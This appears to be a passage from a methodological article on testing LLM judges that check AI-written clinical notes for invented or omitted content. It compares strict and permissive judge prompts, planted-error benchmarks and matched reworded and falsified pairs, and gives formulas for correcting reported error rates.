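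Mistral wrongly rejected "no wheezes, rales, or rhonchi" when a draft said only that the lungs were clear, which means the same thing to a doctor. This error penalises rewording. Mistral also wrongly accepted "no masses" in the abdomen because the draft reported no tenderness. A judge that treats a loosely related finding as proof will accept invented statements.

#### FactEHR and other tests against clinicians

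Munnangi and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on 1,036 pairs of texts that clinical experts had labelled. It recognised 96.1% of the supported statements and 64.7% of the unsupported ones. The published F1 of 0.91 measures how well it identified the supported statements. In about half of the pairs, GPT-4o had to judge whether a list of facts covered a sentence from the original note, so many of the problems it missed were omitted facts rather than invented ones.

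The false alarm rate also depends on how much medical knowledge a statement requires. Given the same prompt that Munnangi and colleagues used on their own data, GPT-4o rejected 24% of the entailed sentences in MedNLI, a public set of sentences that healthcare professionals wrote from patients' histories. Prompt format also affects accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on MedNLI fell from 92.8% to 87.8% when they asked it for an explanation and structured output, although its accuracy rose on a general collection.

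Judges and clinicians can be compared by how often they agree.

| Study | Text and judge | Two clinicians agree | Judge agrees with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Short claims from model-written summaries; Llama 3.1 70B | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Chung and colleagues | Sentences from the same summaries; Llama 3.1 70B | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| *OmitEHR* (2026) | Sentences from hospital records; GPT-5-mini | 81.0% | 70.7% and 68.7% |

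Chung and colleagues conclude that their system exceeds the average clinician, and HLTH (2026) reports a later figure of 93.2%. The comparison favors the system in two ways. Chung and colleagues compared it with the majority view of three clinicians, which is more stable than one clinician's view, and they report the best of many settings on the same statements. Agreement was also easy because most of the statements were supported. Agreement was lower on the statements that matter most in a search for inventions. When at least one clinician had marked a statement in a model-written summary as "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time.

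In *OmitEHR*, a detector of omissions in hospital summaries, GPT-5-mini clearly agreed less with the two clinicians than they did with each other. But in 58 cases where the clinicians agreed with each other and not with the model, an adjudicator sided with the model 26 times. Two clinicians can make the same mistake, so disagreement with them is weak evidence against a judge until someone has checked the disputed sentences.

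All these tests compare clinical text with other clinical text, so none measures how well a judge matches a clinical statement to a patient's everyday words.

### The Augnito experiment

For *Beyond Literal Summarization* in April 2026, Vachhani and colleagues at Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software, had a language model write notes from 100 anonymised dialogue transcripts and had two versions of an LLM judge check them. The strict judge flagged 35.2% of the content on average, the permissive judge flagged 9.1%, and human annotators flagged 10.4%. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that most of the strict judge's flags were caused by its instructions and that the permissive judge nearly matches human judgement.

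The first change was to the prompt, which had instructed the strict judge to mark as hallucinated anything "not directly stated in the conversation". The new prompt allowed paraphrases, equivalent medical terms and reasonable clinical inferences, and instructed the judge to flag a statement only after ruling these out. A typical false alarm from the strict judge was "dyspnea on exertion" for a patient who gets breathless climbing stairs, which is almost exactly the rewording in Note B.

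For each statement, the permissive judge also received entries retrieved from SNOMED CT, the ICD-10 diagnosis codes and lists of brand and generic drug names. It could then look up whether Zestril and lisinopril were the same drug instead of relying on memory.

Finally, the permissive judge could look for support in every section of the extracted facts. The strict judge had rejected a plan to treat *H. pylori* without penicillin because the patient's allergy was listed in the subjective section.

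#### Do the results support the conclusion?

The strict prompt was unsuitable because it contradicted the purpose of a clinical note, and its error rate was more than three times the annotators'. Instructions can also strongly affect such results in other studies. In an audit of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same evidence and changed only its instruction for reviewing possible errors. The share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

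The case for the permissive judge is much weaker, because two scorers can flag similar numbers of statements without flagging the same ones. If the annotators reject 104 of 1,000 statements and the judge rejects 91, with 80 on both lists, the judge has a detection rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 1.2%. With only 20 on both lists, the rates are 19% and 7.9%. The paper does not report the overlap or how well the annotators agreed, and its acknowledgements mention only one doctor who checked the notes.

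The paper includes a table of the two judges' verdicts on 15 statements about one patient. The strict judge flagged 12 and the permissive judge flagged two: a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Vachhani and colleagues say this confirms that the permissive judge does not let real fabrications through. But neither statement appears in the paper's sample note, which gives a family history of peptic ulcers and an allergy to penicillin. The note's real errors are less obvious. One of them, an unsupported "15 pack-year history", has no verdict in the table.

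The permissive judge accepted the GI referral that the doctor never mentioned, because guidelines recommend one for patients who don't improve on the usual drug. The retrieved material was also meant to confirm that items in the plan follow guidelines. This is a poor use of reference material, because a guideline can't prove that this doctor proposed a referral in the way that a drug list can prove that Zestril is lisinopril. Such a judge will also find more support for an invented plan when the plan is more conventional.

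Because the researchers changed everything at once, nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the 26-percentage-point drop. A third judge that accepted synonyms but not inferences would have been especially useful, since even strict scorers can accept synonyms. Piya and Beheshti, for instance, count a diagnosis as a hallucination unless the source states it explicitly. They would reject "Peptic ulcer disease", like the strict judge, but could still accept "emesis", like the permissive one.

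The permissive rules also target errors that the strict judge made on these same 100 transcripts, so the result may not hold for new ones. A company that sells note-writing software benefits when the accepted method counts fewer errors. The experiment is good evidence against requiring explicit statements, but it doesn't show that the permissive judge is accurate.

### A judge tested sentence by sentence

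Gupta and colleagues at Suki AI, another vendor, published a comparison of a judge model's verdicts with human labels, which the Augnito experiment lacks. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the 40 ACI-Bench reference notes that their clinicians had audited, where every sentence already had a human label. They gave the judge the transcript and a list of facts extracted from it, with the transcript taking priority if the two conflicted. The judge had to copy out the relevant passages before giving a verdict.

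| | First clinicians' labels | Labels after adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with invented content | 44 | 102 |
| Precision | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Recall (detection rate) | 0.86 | About 0.97 |
| F1 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The last recall figure follows from the adjudicated precision and F1. Under the original labels, the judge appears to raise four false alarms for every correct flag. After adjudication, it has about 99 correct flags and 75 false alarms, and it misses about three of the confirmed inventions.

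Both sets of labels have weaknesses, so the true precision is probably between 0.21 and 0.57. The adjudicated recall is probably too high because it leaves out any invention that both the clinician and the judge missed.

Six of the 75 remaining false alarms came from errors in the transcript, such as a nonexistent 4 mg dose of the drug Lasix. Another four involved other kinds of fault, such as omissions. The rest were mostly accepted rewordings and conventional phrases, so even a judge that quotes its evidence can penalise a note for being written in the usual style of medical notes. The judge's false alarm rate was only about 4% (75 of 1,776 sentences), but 43% of its flags were wrong.

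Even this precision depends on a strict definition, because Gupta and colleagues count inferences as hallucinations. A scorer who accepts reasonable inferences would count some of the 99 correct flags as incorrect. Giving inferences their own label lets readers decide whether to treat them as errors.

### A judge that quotes first and has four labels

A better instruction would combine the quotation rule with a separate label for each kind of support. In outline, it tells the judge to do the following for each statement:

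1. Read the whole dialogue, with its numbered turns.
2. Copy every turn that bears on the statement, in full. Include the question if the answer is short, and any later correction. If there is no such turn, write "none".
3. Choose one label from the quotation alone:
   - *stated*, if the quotation says the same thing in the same or nearly the same words;
   - *reworded*, if it says the same thing in other words, including a brand name for a generic one;
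   - *inferred*, if a clinician would draw this conclusion about the patient's condition from the quotation, and the note marks any new diagnosis as provisional;
   - *unsupported*, if there is no quotation, if the quotation conflicts with the statement, or if the statement adds a drug, dose, duration, quantity, test, procedure or examination finding.
4. Name any part of the statement that the quotation does not cover, and say whether the problem is a contradiction or an addition.

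The judge may consult a vocabulary to confirm that two terms mean the same thing, but may not use guidelines or normal practice as evidence of what happened at the visit. Before the judge starts, a program removes the conventional phrases on the agreed list and counts them separately.

Contradictions and additions share a label because judges confuse them. Chung and colleagues' system often chose "not supported", its label for contradictions and partial support, where clinicians chose "not addressed". Merging the two labels raised its agreement with clinicians on physicians' summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. The explanation in the last step still records whether a statement is a contradiction or an addition, so a person can check it.

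For each statement, the scorer should save the original sentence, the turn numbers, the quotation, the label and the explanation, along with the prompt and the model's version. A program can then confirm that each quotation occurs in the cited turn, and a clinician can review a disputed label without rereading the whole dialogue. Gupta and colleagues did not run their judge without the quotation rule, so the benefit of quoting first is unmeasured, but it does make a wrong verdict easier to trace.

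#### The five notes

In the table, "takes Zestril" and "for blood pressure" are separate statements, as are their equivalents in the reworded notes. Note C has a fifth statement because it adds an invented dose. The labels were assigned by hand, following the instruction.

| Note | Stated | Reworded | Inferred | Unsupported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copied | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accept |
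| B: reworded | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Accept |
| C: Note A with an invented dose | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Reject: no turn mentions 20 mg |
| D: Note A without "No" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Reject: the patient said "No vomiting" |
| E: Note B without "No" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Reject: the patient said "No vomiting" |

The inferred statement in Notes B and E is "hypertension", which the patient never named. It doesn't have to be marked as provisional because the patient already takes Zestril for blood pressure, so it isn't a new diagnosis. A scorer who rejects all inferences can add the inferred column to the unsupported one, which lowers Note B from 100% to 75%.

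Note D shows why the judge has to copy whole turns. If it quoted only the word "vomiting", the program would find that word in the dialogue, and the judge could label the false statement as "stated". Quoting the full turn, "No vomiting", should make this error much less likely.

The same instruction settles the hardest statements in the Augnito sample. The referral has no supporting quotation, so it is unsupported even if it is sensible. The quotation for the pack-year figure, "Smoked for about fifteen years before that", doesn't give the number of packs. Omissions need a separate check that starts from the dialogue, because when the note leaves out a fact, there is no statement to label.

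## Testing whether a score can tell rewording from invention

A judge that followed the four-label instruction would get all five example notes right, but a real judge may not follow it. To test this, an evaluator can take a sentence that clinicians have traced to the dialogue in an audited note and write two new versions of it. The reworded version changes many words but keeps the meaning, while the falsified version changes a word or two and makes the sentence untrue. A sound score stays level on the reworded version and drops on the falsified one. A score that measures wording does the opposite.

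| Original | Reworded | ROUGE-1 | Falsified | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily | On Zestril, one 10 mg tablet every day | 0.31 | Takes lisinopril 20 mg daily | 0.80 |
| Denies emesis | Has not vomited | 0.00 | Reports emesis | 0.50 |
| Right knee pain | The patient's knee hurts on the right side | 0.36 | Left knee pain | 0.67 |

The figures are ROUGE-1 F1 scores, with the original sentence as the reference. Every falsified sentence scores higher than its reworded partner. A cut-off of 0.45 would reject all three rewordings and accept all three falsified sentences.

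Researchers have tested this distinction on summaries outside medicine. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) compared how scores changed after corrections of factual errors and after harmless edits such as paraphrasing and simplification. Only one score, obtained by prompting ChatGPT, consistently distinguished the two. Two trained scores, MiniCheck and UniEval, changed sharply when an edit introduced a negation but kept the meaning. In a clinical note, such an edit could be as ordinary as changing "afebrile" to "no fever". Yet the same two scores were the most stable overall in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), which applied seven kinds of change, including paraphrase and less varied vocabulary. An evaluator should therefore report results for each kind of rewording separately.

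### Building and checking the pairs

1. Choose statements that clinicians have labelled as supported, and spread them over symptoms, drugs, past illnesses, test results and plans.
2. Write the reworded version by exchanging lay and clinical terms, brand and generic names, or abbreviations and full forms. Some rewordings should move away from the patient's words and others towards them. If they all moved towards the dialogue, a score that rewards copying would pass.
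3. Write the falsified version by changing one fact, such as a dose, a negation, a side of the body or a date. Where possible, take the wrong word from elsewhere in the dialogue. If a patient takes 10 mg of a drug and rates the pain at 5, the false dose can be "5 mg". Coverage then stays the same, so it can't give the answer away.
4. Put each version back into its note, and make the same change wherever the note repeats the fact.
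5. Ask a clinician who has not seen the original to label each version from the dialogue. Keep the pair only if the clinician accepts the reworded version and rejects the falsified one, and report how many pairs failed.
6. Give the scorer one version at a time, in random order, without the original beside it.

The fourth step is harder than it looks because a note can repeat the same fact. When Fox and colleagues built a benchmark from repaired reference notes, they found that 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place in the note. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and a panel of language models rejected 55 of them, mostly because the fact remained somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Similarly, if a dose is falsified but the history still has the right one, the note contradicts itself, and a judge may notice the conflict without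 checking the dialogue.

The fifth step matters most when a language model writes the versions. The 2024 study's researchers used GPT to make the harmless edits. They acknowledge that it may occasionally have introduced a factual error, though they believe this was rare. If a score flagged such an error, the correct flag would look like a false alarm.

Swapping brand and generic drug names is the easiest way to produce a rewording, because a drug list supplies the pairs. Published tests of note scorers do not appear to use these swaps, although the choice of name varies a great deal. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5% of responses written for clinicians that named the antidepressant sertraline, and in 35.3% of those written for patients. A scribe that writes both a chart note and a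 patient handout will probably use both names, and its score shouldn't depend on which text the evaluator checks.

Other synonyms can also cause errors in software that looks for medical terms. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021), replacing terms with synonyms lowered the scores of models based on BERT, an early language model, by an average of 30.8% of their original value. Those models were recognising terms, not judging notes, but a score that depends on recognising terms has the same weakness.

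### Counting the results

Suppose an evaluator builds 200 pairs and gives a judge all three versions of each sentence.

| Version | Flagged as unsupported | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Reworded | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Falsified | 170 of 200 | 85% |

The detection rate is 85%. The false alarm rate is 6% on the original sentences and 15% on the reworded ones, so rewording alone costs nine percentage points. Youden's J combines the two kinds of error in one number:

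J = detection rate − false alarm rate

A perfect scorer has a J of 1, while one that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses has a J of 0. In this example, J is 0.70 when the sound sentences are the reworded ones. Using the originals instead gives 0.79, which makes the judge look better than it is. J can also be negative. It is −1 for ROUGE-1 with a cut-off of 0.45, which misses all three errors in the first table and wrongly flags all three rewordings.

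J gives equal weight to missed inventions and false alarms, but clinics seldom consider them equally bad. The evaluator should therefore always report J together with the two rates it combines.

If a score is continuous, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off, and should choose it using different pairs from those in the test. It also helps to report how often the reworded version scores higher than the falsified one, counting ties as half, because this needs no cut-off. *GO FIGURE* (2020), which sets out conditions for factuality scores, also requires a score to track the level of error. An evaluator can test this by planting one, two and then three errors in the same note.

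A few dozen pairs are too few to estimate a false alarm rate precisely. With 200 reworded sentences and a false alarm rate of 15%, the 95% confidence interval is about five percentage points either way. Measuring a 5% rate to within two points takes about 450 sentences, and more if many of them come from the same dialogues, because those sentences are not independent. Fox and colleagues account for this by resampling whole consultations when they calculate their intervals.

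The unit being scored also matters, because a judge that sorts sentences well can be useless for sorting whole notes. The ACI-Bench notes in the clinicians' audit average 47 sentences. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of faithful sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in 91% of completely faithful notes of that length.

### ACI-Defect: planted errors without harmless rewordings

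The closest existing test for clinical notes is ACI-Defect, which Gupta and colleagues released in November 2026. They took the 40 reference notes from their audit and planted one defect at a time, drawn from eleven kinds, leaving the rest of each note unchanged. A judge's detection counted only if the passage it flagged overlapped the planted one and it named the right kind of defect. The median detection rate across the eleven kinds was 0.95. Three scores that compare a note with the original reference changed by at most 0.037: ROUGE-1, BERTScore and a simplified MEDCON that uses a list of medical words.

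These small changes alone do not prove that the reference scores fail to detect errors. A drop of 0.037 would be informative if harmless rewording lowered the score by only 0.001. As a control, Gupta and colleagues deleted 15% of the words at random, which lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.081. This shows that ROUGE-1 can change, but not how much it changes when a summary is faithfully paraphrased.

ACI-Defect contains no harmless rewordings, but seven of its eleven defects are faults of placement or style. Several of these do not change the facts, so they can partly substitute for harmless rewordings.

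| Planted change | Are the facts still right? | Judge's hits | Drop in ROUGE-1 | Drop in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented normal examination finding | No | 40 of 40 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| "History of" put before a current problem | No | 31 of 33 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Patient's sex swapped | No | 30 of 30 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Sentence moved from the plan to the history | Yes | 27 of 28 | 0.000 | 0.017 |
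| Chief complaint rewritten as a full sentence | Yes | 26 of 26 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Brand names put in lower case | Yes | 13 of 19 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Both reference scores fall most when the chief complaint (the patient's reason for the visit) is rewritten as a full sentence. That drop is about twice the drop for an invented examination finding and many times the drop for the wrong sex. BERTScore also falls further when a true sentence moves to another section than when a false one appears. Scores that measure wording should show this pattern.

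The judges did well on the three changes that make a note false, but each had instructions to look for one particular defect. The judge for the chief complaint was looking for wordiness, so it was correct to flag the longer sentence. ACI-Defect did not test whether a faithfulness judge would flag that sentence as unsupported, so it provides no false alarm rate for rewording.

The results also depend on which model is the judge. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model a narrowly worded question about invented examination findings, neither found any.

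#### What a broad question costs

The most useful experiment in the study compares narrow questions with a broad statement. Clinicians often complain that text is in the wrong section of a note. Gupta and colleagues split this complaint into four narrow questions, such as whether a plan appears in the history, and also gave the same model the complaint as a single broad statement. The model found all 126 misplaced passages with the broad statement and 109 with the narrow questions. But with the broad statement it also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes (70%), and it flagged nearly as many sentences per unaltered note (1.60) as per altered note (1.68). On the three defects for which Gupta and colleagues calculated J, it was 0.30 for the broad statement and 0.72 for the narrow questions.

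Half of those flags concerned content that the narrow rules explicitly allow in the history, such as pertinent negatives, so not all of them were mistakes about the note. The broad question didn't define a proper note, so the judge applied its own standard. Similarly, an instruction to flag "hallucinations" leaves the judge to decide whether "dyspnea" counts as one.

Part of the gap arose because the narrow questions had more careful prompts. When Gupta and colleagues gave both versions the same procedure, rules and examples, the advantage of the narrow questions shrank to between 0.19 and 0.26 on three models. The broad question was better at flagging whole notes when they combined the narrow questions into one verdict per note, because a false alarm on any one of them failed the note. With Gemini, J was 0.62 for the broad question and 0.51 for the combined ones. Narrow questions are still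 better for finding and labelling an error.

Planted errors are also easier to find than natural ones. Gupta and colleagues compared the four narrow judges' output with text that clinicians had marked as misplaced in the same reference notes, and found that the judges had caught only 13% of it. Most of the marks concerned a plan that belonged in the assessment, which none of the four questions covered. A high detection rate on planted errors is therefore a minimum requirement for a scorer, and its detection rate on real notes still has to be measured against clinicians' labels.

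### Omissions need a separate check

Reworded and falsified sentences test how a score treats what is in the note, but Fox and colleagues also tested how it treats missing facts. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, has 500 pairs of notes from 117 consultations. One note in each pair agrees with an audited list of facts from the transcript. The other is identical except for one planted error, which adds or alters a fact in 202 pairs and removes one in 298.

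They tested eight LLM judge designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether the judge checks only for support or also for completeness, whether it answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or eight times. The table shows four of them. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

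| What the judge checks | Answer | Added or altered fact | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes or no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Support | Score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 |

All eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not a fact was missing. The two yes-or-no designs with that instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact and 32% of the clean notes, for a J of about 0.1.

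The high figures for added and altered facts don't show whether these judges tolerate rewording, because both notes in a pair have the same wording apart from the planted error. A judge that marks a note down for "dyspnea" marks down both, so the penalty cancels out in the comparison. Detecting the penalty would require comparing the falsified note with an accurate but reworded one.

An omission check lists the facts mentioned in the dialogue, then looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two versions. A pipeline with separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure, with more room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. J was 0.22 and 0.31 respectively, which is better than 0.1, but both versions still missed most omissions.

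A completeness check cannot replace the faithfulness score. An invented drug doesn't remove anything from the list of facts, so the pipeline's completeness score did worse than all eight judges on added or altered facts, at 0.66. The evaluator needs both and should report them separately.

Neither omission check worked when a fact was missing from one part of the note but stated in another. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a reader in a hurry may not look, although a clinician might argue that nothing is missing from such a note.

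The list also needs a measure of importance, because a good note leaves out much on purpose. *OmitEHR* learns this from old hospital summaries by predicting which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would have used. It then checks whether a new summary covers the most important ones. Two clinicians reviewed its suggestions for 25 hospital stays, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method in which a language model judged importance. *OmitEHR* has not been tried on clinic dialogues yet.

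### Correcting a reported rate

A published rate of invented content mixes real inventions with false alarms. If the true rate is p, the share of statements that a scorer flags is

observed rate = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Solving for p gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The denominator of the fraction is Youden's J. When J is close to 0, the scorer flags faithful and invented statements at about the same rate, so its output can't be used to recover the true rate of invented statements.

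The formula also works backwards. In the Augnito experiment, the strict judge flagged 35.2% of the content and human annotators flagged 10.4%. Suppose the annotators were right and the judge detected 95% of what they found. Its false alarm rate was then

(0.352 − 0.104 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.104) = 0.28

So it wrongly flagged about 28% of the sound statements. Lowering the assumed detection rate to 70% only raises this to 31%. The permissive judge flagged 9.1%, so it found at most 87.5% (9.1/10.4) of what the annotators found, and less if any of its flags were wrong.

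A corrected rate is still unreliable if the scorer is poor. Suppose the strict judge, with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 28%, flags 30% of another scribe's statements. The corrected rate is 0.02/0.67, or 3%. It would be 6% if the false alarm rate were really 26%, and zero if it were 30%. A judge with a false alarm rate of 4% would flag 6.7% of the same statements, and an error of one point in that false alarm rate would move the corrected rate only to about 2% or 4%.

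Both error rates must also come from notes like those under test. Fox and colleagues ran their single-prompt omission check on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission that their earlier audit had confirmed. The check flagged 85.1% of those 87 notes and 44.2% of the others, or 58% of the whole set. An evaluator who corrected that 58% with the rates from the planted errors would get

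(0.58 − 0.062) / (0.369 − 0.062) = 1.69

An omission rate of 169% is impossible, and the right answer for this set is 33%. An impossible result at least warns the evaluator that the error rates don't apply. A smaller mismatch would give a wrong answer that looks perfectly reasonable. (Some of the "others" may contain omissions that the audit missed, so 44.2% is probably too high for the false alarm rate.)

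#### How much of a rate belongs to the scorer

Published rates can differ this much even when the scribes do not. In their audit of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues reviewed 115 notes under several standards. Under a strict instruction, meaning one that made the reviewer reluctant to confirm an error, one model confirmed at least one error in 28% of the notes, and a model from another company did so in 55%. Under a lenient instruction, close to what a colleague might want corrected before signing, the first model confirmed at least one error in 97%. The strict instruction therefore gave the scribes a better result, whereas the strict judge in the Augnito experiment gave a worse one.

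Fox and colleagues also cite a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), who work for a scribe vendor. An automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the vendor's notes, while unaided clinicians flagged them in 6.2%. If the clinicians were right, the automated reviewer wrongly flagged at least 19% of the sound notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty ones. The correction formula can't be used to determine which was right, because it requires labels that both sides accept.

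Those labels are hard to get. In another study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa. This is another reason to use planted pairs, where the evaluator knows which fact changed.

Many studies publish too little information for readers to apply the correction. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of how researchers test LLM judges, lists measures that include correlation with experts, running time and cost. A correlation shows whether a judge ranks notes much as experts do, but readers can't calculate a false alarm rate from it.

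### Comparing systems at equal coverage

A single pair of error rates is not enough to compare two scribes if one of them rewords more. Suppose a judge flags 90% of inventions, but also wrongly flags 2% of faithful statements copied from the dialogue and 12% of faithful reworded ones. Scribe X copies 80% of its statements and Scribe Y copies 40%. For both scribes, 3% of the copied statements and 3% of the reworded ones are inventions.

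| | Flagged, copied statements | Flagged, reworded statements | Flagged overall | Flagged overall if half were copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe X | 4.6% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 9.5% |
| Scribe Y | 4.6% | 14.3% | 10.5% | 9.5% |

Scribe Y appears to invent far more than Scribe X, although the two are equally faithful. The difference disappears when the evaluator compares like with like:

1. Run both scribes on the same dialogues.
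2. Calculate the coverage of every statement and sort the statements into bands, such as below 50%, 50% to 80%, and above 80%.
3. Measure the judge's detection and false alarm rates separately in each band, using matched pairs, and correct each band's rate.
4. Average the bands with the same weights for both scribes.

In the example, the correction gives 3% in each band: (0.046 − 0.02)/0.88 for the copied statements and (0.143 − 0.12)/0.78 for the reworded ones. Because the rates are equal, the weights don't affect the average. They do when a scribe invents more in one band than another, so the evaluator should publish the results for each band as well as the average.

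This method can mislead because invented content often uses words that are not in the dialogue, so an invention can move a statement into a lower coverage band. Coverage then depends partly on the error as well as on style. To check for this, clinicians can read a random sample of low-coverage statements from each scribe without knowing which scribe wrote them. Plotting each scribe's faithfulness against its coverage under several prompts, as in the news study by Ladhak and colleagues, avoids sorting individual statements but requires access to the prompts.

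### What a report should contain

Readers can't tell from a single faithfulness percentage whether a scribe invents information or just rewords the source. The table gives a minimum set of results, with made-up figures for one scribe.

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying | Coverage 71%, compared with 76% for the reference notes from the same dialogues |
| Supported rewording | 57% of statements |
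| Clinical inference | 5% of statements |
| Invention, by severity | 3.0% of statements after correction: 0.5% critical, 1.5% supporting, 1.0% peripheral |
| Omission | 9% of the facts that belonged in the note |
| The scorer's own errors | 95% detection and 4% false alarms on 450 matched pairs; 6.7% of statements flagged before correction |

The severity grades come from Fox and colleagues. A critical error could plausibly change the patient's care or safety, a supporting error makes the record worse but doesn't change what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence. The omission check needs separate detection and false alarm rates, measured on notes with a fact removed.

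The report should also name the judge model and its version, print its full instruction and describe what the scribe received besides the conversation. This last detail can change the result. The scribes that Fox and colleagues audited had no patient records, and some made up names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors lowered the share of notes with a confirmed error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

A report should give the denominator of every error rate, because errors per statement, per note and per fact in the dialogue are different quantities. If the evaluator didn't look for a type of error, its entry should read "not measured" instead of zero.
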